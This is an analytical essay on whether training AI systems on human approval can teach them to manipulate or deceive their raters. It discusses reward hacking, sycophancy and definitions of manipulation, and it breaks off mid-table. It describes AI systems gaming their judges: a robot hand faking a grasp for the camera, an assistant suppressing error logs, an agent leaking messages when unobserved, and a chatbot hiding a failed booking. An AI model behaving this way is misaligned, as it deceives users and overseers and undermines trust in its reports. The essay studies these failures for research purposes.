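# Whether optimising for human approval can produce AI systems that manipulate human beliefs

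## How human approval becomes a training signal

Developers often train AI systems on human approval. People say which of a system's outputs they prefer, and training makes that kind of output more likely. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it was responsible for much of ChatGPT's early success. The method suits tasks that nobody can specify exactly, such as writing a helpful answer. But a system can win approval either by doing good work or by getting people to believe that the work is good. Since the mid-2010s, some researchers have worried that training will reward the second, and that a capable enough system will learn to manipulate the people who judge it.

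In an early and fairly innocent example from 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to teach a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Human raters watched short video clips of its attempts and picked the better ones. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it "only appeared to be grasping it". The raters had one camera angle and couldn't judge depth, so they mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as depth cues.

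Some of the hand's movements happened to look like success to the raters, and training made those movements more frequent. Nobody programmed the hand to fool anyone, and nothing in the set-up required it to model what the raters could see.

### The training loop

In reinforcement learning a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. In an Atari game the score can serve as the reward. For scrambling an egg there is no obvious formula. People could hand out the rewards themselves, but these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch all of it would cost far too much. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, got round this by training a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the people. Three processes run side by side:

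1. The system acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. A person sees pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better, or that they are equally good, or that they don't compare.
3. The reward model changes to fit the choices that the person has made so far.

People give only choices here, never scores, so the method needs a rule that connects the two. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the total reward that the model predicts for each clip. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is then

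$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

The predicted chance that a person prefers one option to another depends only on the difference between their total rewards. Equal totals give each option a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option about 73%, and a lead of two gives it about 88%. Chess ratings are used to predict the winner of a game in much the same way. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people actually made as likely as possible under the model.

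Christiano and colleagues also allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Random errors average out over enough comparisons, but the mistake about the robot hand doesn't, because everyone who looks through that camera errs in the same direction. The reward model therefore learns the mistake as part of what people want.

The method needs little human time. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. About 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips over some 70 hours of simulated experience. DeepMind (2017) estimated that a person has to review around 0.1% of the system's behaviour. For the rest, the reward is the reward model's prediction of what a person would have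 said.

For a chatbot, people judge written answers instead of clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three basic steps: train a language model to follow users' questions, collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings.

### What is wanted, what people like, what the score measures

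Training on human approval involves three things that are easy to confuse: what the developer wants (a ball in the hand's grip), what people rate highly (a clip in which the ball looks gripped), and the number that training increases. That number is often called the proxy reward, and in RLHF it is the reward model's output.

The reward model's score can diverge from people's ratings even when no one has made a mistake. Christiano and colleagues tried gathering all their comparisons at the start of training and adding none later. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so it kept the same volley going almost indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what makes good play, and the comparisons had stopped before anyone could correct it. Collecting new comparisons throughout training addresses this kind of failure. DeepMind presented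 this as a safety feature, since a person can spot bad behaviour and correct it.

But people can only correct errors they notice. More comparisons from the same camera would have reinforced the reward model's error about the robot hand, whereas changing what the raters saw helped correct it.

Both cases are reward hacking, which means raising the proxy reward without doing better at the intended task. The robot hand is also an example of feedback gaming, the kind of reward hacking that matters for manipulation, in which the system raises its score by influencing or deceiving the person who gives it.

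Human ratings can work better than a formula. In the driving game Enduro, raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars, and the resulting system outperformed a standard algorithm that learned from the game's own score. A gap between the rating and the official goal can therefore help. The danger arises when training optimises strongly for the rating in cases where the rating is wrong. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks something well tends to stop tracking it once people make the measure their target.

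### Other sources of reward

Contractors' comparisons are now one of several training signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. An update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users to the mix. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had begun flattering users.

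Unlike a contractor comparing answers, a user who gives a thumbs-up is usually reacting to one answer about their own problem, with no instructions on how to judge it, and may strongly want to hear a particular reply.

Engagement, meaning how much people use a product, can shape a system even when it is never part of the reward. Before a launch, OpenAI tests a promising model on a small number of users and looks at their usage patterns, clicks and side-by-side preferences. Choosing which model to release based on these figures still selects for whatever raises them, though much more weakly than training does, because there are only a few models to choose from.

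In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model replaces the human judge, sometimes using a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular request. This costs less than human feedback, but a model can also give high ratings to answers that only look good. In another proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which one is rewarded, in the hope that each will expose what the other is hiding.

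A computer can check some answers, such as a sum with a known result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. A system trained on such answers may still cheat the checker, but it gains nothing by changing anyone's mind. Lambert describes this training as the newest kind of "post-training", the work that turns a raw language model into a usable one, and RLHF as now just one part of that work. By his account, RLHF now deals largely with style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to put into numbers. This narrows the problem a good deal, but it remains for advice, explanation and matters of opinion, where no checker exists and a confident tone strongly affects how people judge an answer.

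### The argument in five premises

The case that training on approval can produce manipulation goes like this:

1. The score reflects somebody's judgement of the work, which is not the same as the truth about it.
2. A system can raise that judgement by changing what the judge believes, without improving the work.
3. Training finds behaviour that does this, and reinforces it.
4. Some of that behaviour is manipulation.
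5. Opponents, better judges and changed objectives do not fully prevent it.

The robot hand is a small example of premises 1 to 3. It gives little support to premise 5, since adding a few white lines was enough to fix the problem.

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition when the reward comes from ratings, clicks or verdicts, but it fails for answers that a computer can check. Premise 2 depends on how easily people's judgement can be swayed, and on whether doing better work is an easier way to get a higher rating. If it is, training may produce better work instead.

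A sceptic has some grounds to doubt premise 3, which is a claim about which behaviours training will find. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a system happens to try. Early attempts at deception would probably be clumsy, and raters may well catch them and mark them down, so that training never reaches skilful deception. Whether this happens is a question for experiment.

Premise 4 depends on what counts as manipulation, which philosophers dispute. The hand took advantage of a weakness in the raters' view of the scene, yet few people would call it manipulative. Premise 5 depends heavily on the word "fully". If a defence stopped nearly all manipulation, the premise would still be true but the remaining danger would be small, so the important question is how much manipulation would remain.

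### Who raised the worry early

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, had described the problem before he developed the method. In his mid-2010s essay *Approval directed agents*, he imagined an agent called Arthur that always takes the action its overseer, Hugh, would rate highest after long thought. Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximises his approval "might find those actions and take them".

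Christiano proposed avoiding this by applying the same test to Arthur's internal steps. Hugh would not approve of a search for flaws in his own ratings, so Arthur would not carry one out. The essay describes the alternative, searching over agents as black boxes and judging them only by their behaviour, as worrying but fortunately unlikely. Present-day training is uncomfortably close to this alternative, because a score on the outputs shapes the network and for the most part nobody approves the steps in between.

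In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) wrote that he had expected since 2015 that simple versions of RLHF would run into trouble, because evaluating the consequences of an action is hard. He went ahead anyway, partly to get the basic method working so that people could study how it fails, including how systems come to mislead their overseers. Some critics feared that RLHF would hide problems by removing behaviour that looks bad and leaving bad behaviour that looks fine. Christiano answered that researchers can deliberately train a model under a weak overseer and then check its outputs with a stronger one.

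*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) extended the worry from single raters to whole societies. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and keep the ones that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much faster, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Christiano expected people to patch the bad measures for a while, until the systems became too complicated for that.

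Some of the best objections are in the comments on that post. Carl Shulman asked whether such systems wouldn't simply tamper with the cameras people use to watch them. Christiano replied that most routes to tampering would show visible hints along the way, that a weaker AI could recognise and penalise these, and that this protection would break down only quite late. Shulman also thought that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to undo things like click-maximising manipulation. These comments from 2019 are informed guesses without data, but they are early versions of the case against premises 3 and 5.

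Christiano credited Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, with the clearest example of the gap, the difference between persuading someone and helping them work out what is true. In 2018 Wei Dai compared human judgement to an image classifier, which does well on familiar pictures but fails badly on pictures designed to confuse it. An AI that sincerely tries to find what people like best could in effect be searching for the inputs on which their judgement fails. People can check a gut reaction by reasoning it through, but Wei Dai thought that reasoning has the same weakness, since an argument can be extremely persuasive and wrong. He also pointed out that anyone can test whether manipulation worked by checking whether the target was persuaded, whereas a defender first has to tell manipulation apart from useful information.

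In 2021 Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, argued that commercial training could favour persuasion over accuracy. A company can train a system to persuade by asking raters whether they feel persuaded, but training it to explain correctly requires experts who can check the explanations. Persuasion can also succeed within a short conversation, and it generates the plentiful feedback that machine learning needs. Barnes concluded that a company could unintentionally build a system that tells customers what they want to hear. However, she considered the evidence that existing persuasion techniques work to be mixed, and she thought evolution should have made people fairly hard for untrusted strangers to manipulate. She estimated that the threat from persuasion, as distinct from other alignment failures, was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat from more standard scenarios.

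## What it means to manipulate a belief

Whether training on approval produces manipulation depends partly on the definition of manipulation. A definition that requires a deliberate plan would exclude the robot hand and perhaps every chatbot so far, while one that counts any influence on belief would include a maths tutor teaching pupils. Philosophers have disagreed about where to draw the line since at least the 1970s.

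### Bypassing, tricking, pressing and hiding

*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reviews attempts to define manipulation. One proposal is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked the way people imagine, but Noggle thinks it almost certainly doesn't. Few other kinds of manipulation fit this definition. Someone who exaggerates the benefits of a plan to a friend, or makes the friend feel guilty for refusing it, still engages the friend's reasoning. Widening the definition to cover every non-rational influence would include too much, such as wearing a good suit to an interview.

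On the trickery account, a manipulator gives someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion. A belief is faulty if it is false, and an emotion is faulty if it doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by filling him with false beliefs and baseless jealousy. Supporters of this account disagree about whose standard applies. Noggle argued in 1996 that the manipulator must aim to produce a state that falls short of the manipulator's own standards, while others look to what is objectively faulty. The two standards usually coincide among people, but the choice matters a great deal for a chatbot because Noggle's version seems to require the chatbot to have views about which beliefs are good ones.

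Neither account covers nagging, sulking or emotional blackmail, which people readily call manipulative although nobody is fooled. These cases motivate another account, on which manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than rational persuasion and weaker than coercion. In a standard example, a doctor makes it clear that refusing a drug will upset him, and the patient takes it to avoid upsetting him, still not convinced that taking it is best. Pressure mostly changes people's actions rather than their beliefs. It could still matter for training on approval, because giving a rating is an action, and a chatbot that acted wounded by low ratings might get higher ones.

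In the most influential account in work on technology, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using digital tools to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They see the deeper harm as a loss of autonomy, beyond any money the victim loses. An obvious objection is that guilt trips are manipulative even though the victim usually notices them. Defenders of the hidden-influence view reply that someone who notices a guilt trip either can't resist it, and so is coerced, or could resist it but gives in to a bad reason. In both cases, they argue, the decision is still the person's own. This reply is consistent, but it excludes cases that most people would call manipulation.

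Noggle (2025) now proposes that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a weak-willed choice. Shlomo Cohen, in a book published the same year, gives up on strict definitions and treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, so an influence can be more or less like the clear cases.

### Four things to look for in an AI system

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. All four are hard to measure.

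A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward in training. The reward formula alone won't always show whether this incentive exists, because it depends on the whole training set-up. Researchers can draw a causal diagram and look for a path to the reward that runs through a person's beliefs (a control incentive), but they have to decide what to include, and beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Even when the incentive exists, training may never find the behaviour, and the behaviour can also appear without the incentive, since a language model can pick up manipulative lines from the novels in its training data.

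Covertness is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Asking people whether they know is unreliable, because they may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself can prompt them to say yes. It's also unclear what they would need to know for the influence not to count as covert. Hardly anyone understands how a chatbot arrives at its answers, so under a loose reading of the definition, everything a chatbot does is covert.

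Hiding the aim does seem to matter in practice. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that pointed out the chatbot's tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective. The interface also explained how each tactic could affect them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the aim from that of being warned.

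Judging harm requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A person's earlier opinions are a poor baseline, because opinions change all the time without manipulation and many of those changes are good. Carroll and colleagues discuss estimating how a user's preferences would have drifted without a recommender system, the software that chooses what a platform shows. But "without" could mean a random feed, a chronological one or no platform at all, and choosing between them is partly a political decision. Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a maths tutor's teaching.

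The remaining axis, intent, causes the most trouble and needs a longer discussion.

### Persuasion, deception and other neighbours

Suppose a chatbot on an airline's website earns its reward from selling travel insurance and from customers' ratings.

| Kind of influence | What it involves | What the chatbot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Open reasons that the person can check | Point out, correctly, that the policy covers cancelled flights |
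| Manipulation | Exploiting a weakness in the person's judgement | Stir up the customer's fear of flying just before quoting the price |
| Deception | Causing a false belief that serves the system's objective | Imply that the customer's bank card provides no cover when it does |
| Coercion | Removing every acceptable alternative | Withhold a ticket the customer has paid for until they buy |
| Sycophancy | Agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy | Call a risky plan to travel uninsured a smart one |
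| Honest error | Causing a false belief that serves no objective | Misread the policy and understate what it covers |

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, treat deception as one kind of manipulation and manipulation as one kind of persuasion, using "persuasion" in a broad sense that other writers reject. They also distinguish strategic deception, in which a system that can give true answers gives false ones when it has an incentive to. A hallucination, in which a language model makes something up with no pattern of gain, is at most non-strategic deception, and they concede that "misleading output" may be a better name for it.

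It is harder to say whether sycophancy is manipulation. Smith and colleagues list it among the ways an AI system can steer its users, but a model that agrees with everyone may simply have a bad habit. The case for calling it manipulation is much stronger if the model flatters people because flattered people give better ratings.

### Hard cases

Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't want you to board a plane can tell you about recent plane crashes. Everything they say is true, but you come away thinking flying is much more dangerous than it is. A rater who checked each fact would find no errors. The trickery account fits this case well, because the belief is false and the fear is out of proportion. But every answer leaves something out, and Jones and Bergen doubt that a clear line separates fair from manipulative selection of facts.

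Another case is a charity that tells a moving story about one child. Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind once proposed a definition based on bypassed deliberation, faulty states of mind and repercussions, and acknowledged that it might wrongly classify a harmless story that plays on the emotions as manipulation. The trickery account again handles the case better. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body cause fear without adding information, but the fear fits because smoking is frightening. Similarly, the charity's story is fine if the child's situation is real and typical. If the charity invented the child, the story is a trick, even though a good cause may justify it.

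Opt-out organ donation is different because it can work without changing anyone's beliefs. When the form makes people donors unless they object, far more are registered, largely because changing a default takes effort. Carroll and colleagues describe this kind of nudge as possibly a beneficial manipulation, but note the complaint that it overrides people's autonomy. Defenders of nudges say that a form must have some default, much as a chatbot must mention some option first. Noggle gives the good reply that you can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle you to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

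Flattery that the user has asked for may not be manipulation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) describes manipulation as covert pursuit of an undisclosed objective to which the user hasn't consented. A user who asks for a pep talk before an interview has consented, and knows how much weight to give the praise. Carroll and colleagues would likewise call this persuasion, since the person knows about the influence and agrees to it. But the consent covers only what the user asked for. Someone who asks a chatbot to be nice about their novel hasn't agreed to believe that it is ready for publishers, and a user who gave earlier praise a thumbs-up hasn't thereby asked for more.

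A final example is an assistant that fails to book a restaurant table and, instead of admitting it, persuades the customer that the evening out wasn't worth having. An experiment on training with user feedback produced this kind of behaviour. The assistant has an incentive, because a contented customer gives a better rating. The persuasion is covert, because the customer doesn't know the real reason for the advice, and harmful, because the customer loses the chance to book somewhere else. Whether it counts as manipulation then depends on whether the assistant meant to change the customer's mind.

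### Can a system manipulate without intending to?

Many definitions include intent without much discussion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, a manipulator "deliberately" circumvents or degrades someone's capacity to reason. Carroll and colleagues include intent because too much would count as manipulation without it. A system that tries things at random early in training might mislead someone once, by luck, and never do so again. They want intent to pick out systems that reliably act on an incentive, but they define it as behaviour that one can understand as "a reasoning or planning process" about how an action affects an objective. These standards differ, because a reflex can be reliable without involving any planning.

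Ordinary usage supports the view that manipulation requires a plan, or at least some model of the victim. A mirage reliably misleads thirsty travellers, but nobody says that it manipulates them. The usual definition of deception also requires an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false. The distinction matters in practice too, because a system that keeps track of what a person believes can adjust when the person grows suspicious, while a system with one misleading habit can't.

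People can manipulate each other without a plan. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that it's enough to aim at getting one's way and be reckless about how. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman, Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty and look like a manipulative attempt to do so, but Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents before they have anything like a theory of what their parents think. Michael Klenk treats manipulation as a kind of negligence, where the influencer doesn't care whether the method gives the other person good reasons.

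Noggle considers an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps whichever gets people to buy more. It could easily settle on designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. He lists several possible responses without choosing among them. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that the algorithm doesn't manipulate. We could also say that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense, or blame the designer for taking too little care.

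Lawmakers haven't settled whether manipulation must be intentional either. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. The European Parliament's 2023 amendments to the AI Act were ambiguous. They covered "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which implies intent, but applied whether distorting behaviour was the objective or only the effect. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) tried to clarify the amendments.

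The mirage misleads travellers, but that isn't why it exists, whereas the website's design is there because it worked on people. So reliably misleading people is not enough to count as manipulation, and a conscious plan may not be necessary.

### A test for intent

Some computer scientists have turned that "because" into a test that needs no claims about consciousness. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this by considering another action the agent could have chosen. If that action would have been just as good for the agent had it also been guaranteed to bring about the outcome, the agent intended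 the outcome.

In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it was a side effect, even though he knew it would happen.

The same reasoning works for the restaurant. Let $R$ be the customer's rating and $B$ the customer's new belief that the evening isn't worth it. The assistant intends to cause $B$ by steering the customer away, rather than admitting the failure, if

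$$E_{\text{steer}}[R] \le E_{\text{admit}}[R \text{ with } B \text{ guaranteed}]$$

Suppose that steering earns an average rating of 0.8 and admitting the failure earns 0.3. If the customer were going to lose interest anyway, admitting the failure would also earn 0.8, because the customer would not mind losing a table they no longer wanted. The condition therefore holds, and the assistant intended to change the customer's mind. The customer's partner may also be disappointed, but that is a side effect, because guaranteeing the disappointment would leave the rating for admitting the failure at 0.3. Ward and colleagues also require the guaranteed set of outcomes to be as small as possible. Otherwise, the partner's disappointment could be included with $B$ and count as intended.

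Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can only intend what it believes it can affect. This improves on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's earlier work, which can count a lucky outcome as intended. For example, a video app's reward might be highest when users fall asleep with it running, which the app can't bring about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's fuller definition implies that the app intends only the viewing it gets from sleepers, because that is its best possible outcome.

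Nobody can look up a chatbot's beliefs and goals, so Ward and colleagues also give a version that relies on behaviour. It tests whether the system acts differently when the outcome it may be aiming for is already guaranteed. They asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, and it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help. In the restaurant example, a tester could have the customer say they no longer want to go. If the assistant then admits that the booking failed, its steering was probably meant to change the customer's mind. It would also help to check whether the assistant criticises restaurants when the booking goes through, since an honest mistake about the food should appear in both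 cases.

The test can give the wrong answer, because changing a prompt can change much more than the one outcome a tester wants to hold fixed. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user bomb-making. More likely, the added sentence led GPT-4 to recognise what the text was.

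A second difficulty is that rewarding a system for something doesn't show that the system is trying to achieve it. Ward and colleagues discuss a video-game agent that was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers put the coin in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and kept running right. By the behavioural test, it had never intended to get the coin. Similarly, a chatbot that earned high ratings by misleading people may have learned only to sound confident.

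The test gives different results for the robot hand depending on whether it is applied to the finished hand or to its training. If the raters were guaranteed to see a successful grasp, the finished hand would presumably move just as before, since it has no information about the raters, so by this test it intends nothing. But if the hand were retrained under the same guarantee, nothing would favour hovering in front of the camera. Training therefore responded to the raters' mistake, even though the finished hand doesn't. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) instead locates intent in the design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for an algorithm's structure. By that definition, misleading the raters would not be intentional at all, because the hand's developers wanted a real grasp.

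Applying the test during retraining is the better way to assess the claim that training on approval produces manipulation, because that claim is about what training rewards. Testing the finished system is more useful for judging how dangerous it is, because a system that adapts to what its judge believes could look for a way around fixes like the white lines.

### A working definition

Here, manipulation means influence that works by exploiting weaknesses in someone's judgement rather than by giving them good reasons. A system manipulates if it does this reliably and because it is rewarded for it, so that removing the reward, in training or afterwards, would remove the behaviour. Deception means causing a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's objective. Neither requires a conscious plan or a false statement. Covertness and harm make a case worse, and usually easier to recognise,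 but they aren't necessary.

By this standard, the restaurant assistant is manipulative if it passes the tests above. The robot hand deceived its raters, so if deception counts as manipulation, it also manipulated them in a minimal way. That sounds odd, perhaps because the raters were misled more by a camera angle than by a flaw in their reasoning.

The definition excludes open pressure such as nagging. It also excludes manipulative phrases that a model has merely copied from its training text, unless some reward reinforces them. It doesn't settle who is to blame for manipulation. Its weakest point is the phrase "good reasons", which philosophers understand in several incompatible ways. Two careful people could disagree about whether a one-sided but accurate answer is manipulative, which limits how precisely any experiment can count such cases.

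## When a system gains by changing its judge

Training on approval reinforces manipulation only if manipulation earns more reward than the alternatives. Whether it does depends on how the system's actions, its judge's beliefs and its reward affect one another, which developers can often work out before training.

### Tracing the route to the reward

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams, which show what affects what. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for the reward, and circles for whatever else matters. Arrows run from causes to effects, except that an arrow into the square shows what the system can observe when it decides.

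The simplest useful diagram for a chatbot has a square for its answer, a circle for what the rater comes to believe about the answer, and a diamond for the rating, which is the chatbot's reward. One arrow runs from the answer to the belief it affects, and another runs from the belief to the rating. The chatbot has a control incentive on the belief if it can raise its reward by changing that belief. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a variable if, and only if, a chain of arrows leads from the decision (here, the answer) through that variable to the reward.

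The exact definition changes one thing at a time. Let $U$ be the reward when the chatbot follows its best policy (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), and let $X$ be the rater's belief. Now suppose the answer stays the same, but the belief becomes what it would have been after some other answer $d$. Call the reward in that case $U_{X_d}$. There is a control incentive on $X$ if, for every best policy,

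$$E[U_{X_d}] \neq E[U]$$

In other words, the belief makes a difference to the reward all by itself.

Effects that have no bearing on the reward don't count, just as destroying Alice's car was not Bob's aim when he burned down his garage. Useful changes that the system can't make don't count either. A recommender might get more clicks if users arrived with stronger opinions, but it can't alter the opinions they arrive with. An earlier version of the framework, in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), did count such changes, and *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised it for overstating what shapes an agent's behaviour.

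The three-shape diagram proves less than it seems to, because every system that people rate, even an honest one, has a path through their beliefs. Good work also earns its rating by convincing the rater that it is good. A more informative diagram adds a circle for the real quality of the work. One route then runs from the answer to its quality, then to the rater's belief, and then to the rating. A second route skips quality and runs straight from the answer to the belief, for example through confident wording or a convenient omission. Manipulation requires this second route. When a computer checks the answer, there is no control incentive on beliefs.

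A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagram can't show how strong the incentive is, or whether it outweighs the incentive to do better work. That depends partly on how easily the system can influence people. Carroll and colleagues point out that a system whose outputs barely affect anyone has little to gain from trying to change people, while one that can influence them easily will often gain from it. A more precise answer requires quantitative analysis.

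### When hiding a failure pays

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose an assistant has failed at a task. If it admits the failure, the rater gives it 0.2. If it hides the failure, it gets 0.9 when the rater doesn't notice and 0 when the rater does. Let $c$ be the chance that the rater notices. Hiding earns more on average if

$$0.9(1 - c) > 0.2$$

which holds until $c$ passes about 78%. A rater who caught three attempts out of four would still be rewarding concealment, because hiding would earn 0.225 on average and admitting 0.2.

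This threshold is so high because the rater gives honest admissions a low score. If an admission earned 0.6, hiding a failure would score better on average only while the rater caught fewer than a third of attempts. Lowering the score for a discovered failure to −1 would, on its own, reduce the threshold to about 37%.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, base a general argument on the fact that training penalises only the violations that someone notices. They compare this to drivers slowing down for a speed camera and then speeding up again. In their main example, an email agent must keep other people's messages private while it negotiates a deal. The talks stall, and leaking a message would rescue them. One possible policy never leaks, and another leaks only when nobody would notice. When reviewers would spot a leak, neither policy leaks and both earn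 the same reward. When reviewers score the episode but would miss the leak, the leaking policy closes the deal and earns more. When nobody scores the episode, it has no effect on training. So training never favours the policy that always complies, and sometimes favours the one that leaks.

Baum and colleagues claim only the direction of the effect, not its strength. The strength depends on how often success requires a violation that nobody notices, and on how much more training rewards success than an honest report that the task can't be done. If honest work nearly always succeeds, the two policies will rarely earn different rewards. Their argument is about rules in general, but it readily applies to hidden failures, since concealing a failure is one way to keep a rater from noticing a violation.

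### A judge who sees only part of what happened

The illustration took the chance of detection as given. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what determines it. In their model, the system sees everything, but the person giving feedback sees only part of what happens and has to guess the rest. The person compares these guesses, and the reward model learns from the comparisons as though the person had seen everything.

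Let $G$ be the true value of what the system did on some occasion, and $G_{\text{obs}}$ the value the person would expect from what they saw. The person can err in two directions:

$$E^+ = \max(0,\; G_{\text{obs}} - G) \qquad E^- = \max(0,\; G - G_{\text{obs}})$$

$E^+$ is how much the person overestimates the work, and $E^-$ is how much they underestimate it. Their averages over everything a policy does are $\bar{E}^+$ and $\bar{E}^-$. $J$ is the policy's average true value, and $J_{\text{obs}}$ is its average apparent value. With unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$, whose work looks best on average.

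Lang and colleagues define two failures, each relative to a reference policy, for which they use the policy that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** $\bar{E}^+$ and $J_{\text{obs}}$ are both higher than under the reference policy. The person overestimates the work more, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification:** $\bar{E}^-$ and $J$ are both lower than under the reference policy. The person underestimates the work less, but the work is worse.

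They prove that if the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, it must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the person. The main idea takes one line, because apparent value is true value plus overestimation minus underestimation:

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \bar{E}^+ - \bar{E}^-$$

If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, it has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$. By the equation, it must also have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation together with a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$, and overjustification is less underestimation together with a lower $J$.

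In one example, an assistant installs software while the user reads a log, and it can add a short command that suppresses error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the user can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or tried, failed and hid the errors. A user who rarely suspects hidden errors will prefer a log without errors to one full of them, so training favours hiding them. In a small simulation, the assistant switched between hiding errors and installing normally exactly where the theory predicted.

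A user's suspicion can also cause problems. In another example, the log shows nothing when an installation succeeds unless the assistant turns on detailed messages, which the user would rather not read. If the user assumes that no message means the assistant skipped the job, training favours the detailed messages. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification and compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, when fifteen minutes would have been enough, and leaves no time to plan the next step. The adviser learns more about the student's work but gets less out of the meeting. A policy can also hide bad luck and sacrifice some performance to make good luck visible.

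A perfectly rational judge who knew exactly how the system behaves would avoid both failures, because apparent and true value would then match, but nobody is in that position. Even a precise account of how the user reads logs may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so no one can learn from comparisons how much the user would mind the suppression.

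The theorem describes the policy the judge would rate highest given unlimited data, and real training may stop well short of that. On the other hand, Lang and colleagues assume a fairly sensible judge, who considers what might have happened and prefers the better average outcome. This judge can't be flattered or frightened, and errs only because of incomplete information and mistaken guesses about the rest. The model also leaves out systems that tell people how things went, such as an investment manager that reports gains it never made. A chatbot that talks to its judge therefore has more ways to mislead than the theorem covers.

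### How far ahead the rewards lie

Hiding a failure increases a system's reward immediately. Other kinds of influence reduce reward at first and increase it only later, so whether training favours them depends on the optimisation horizon, which is how long after an action a reward can come and still be credited to it.

Here is another illustration with invented numbers. A chatbot can give an honest reply or one designed to keep the user coming back.

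| Reply | Reward now | Reward later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Hooks the user | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

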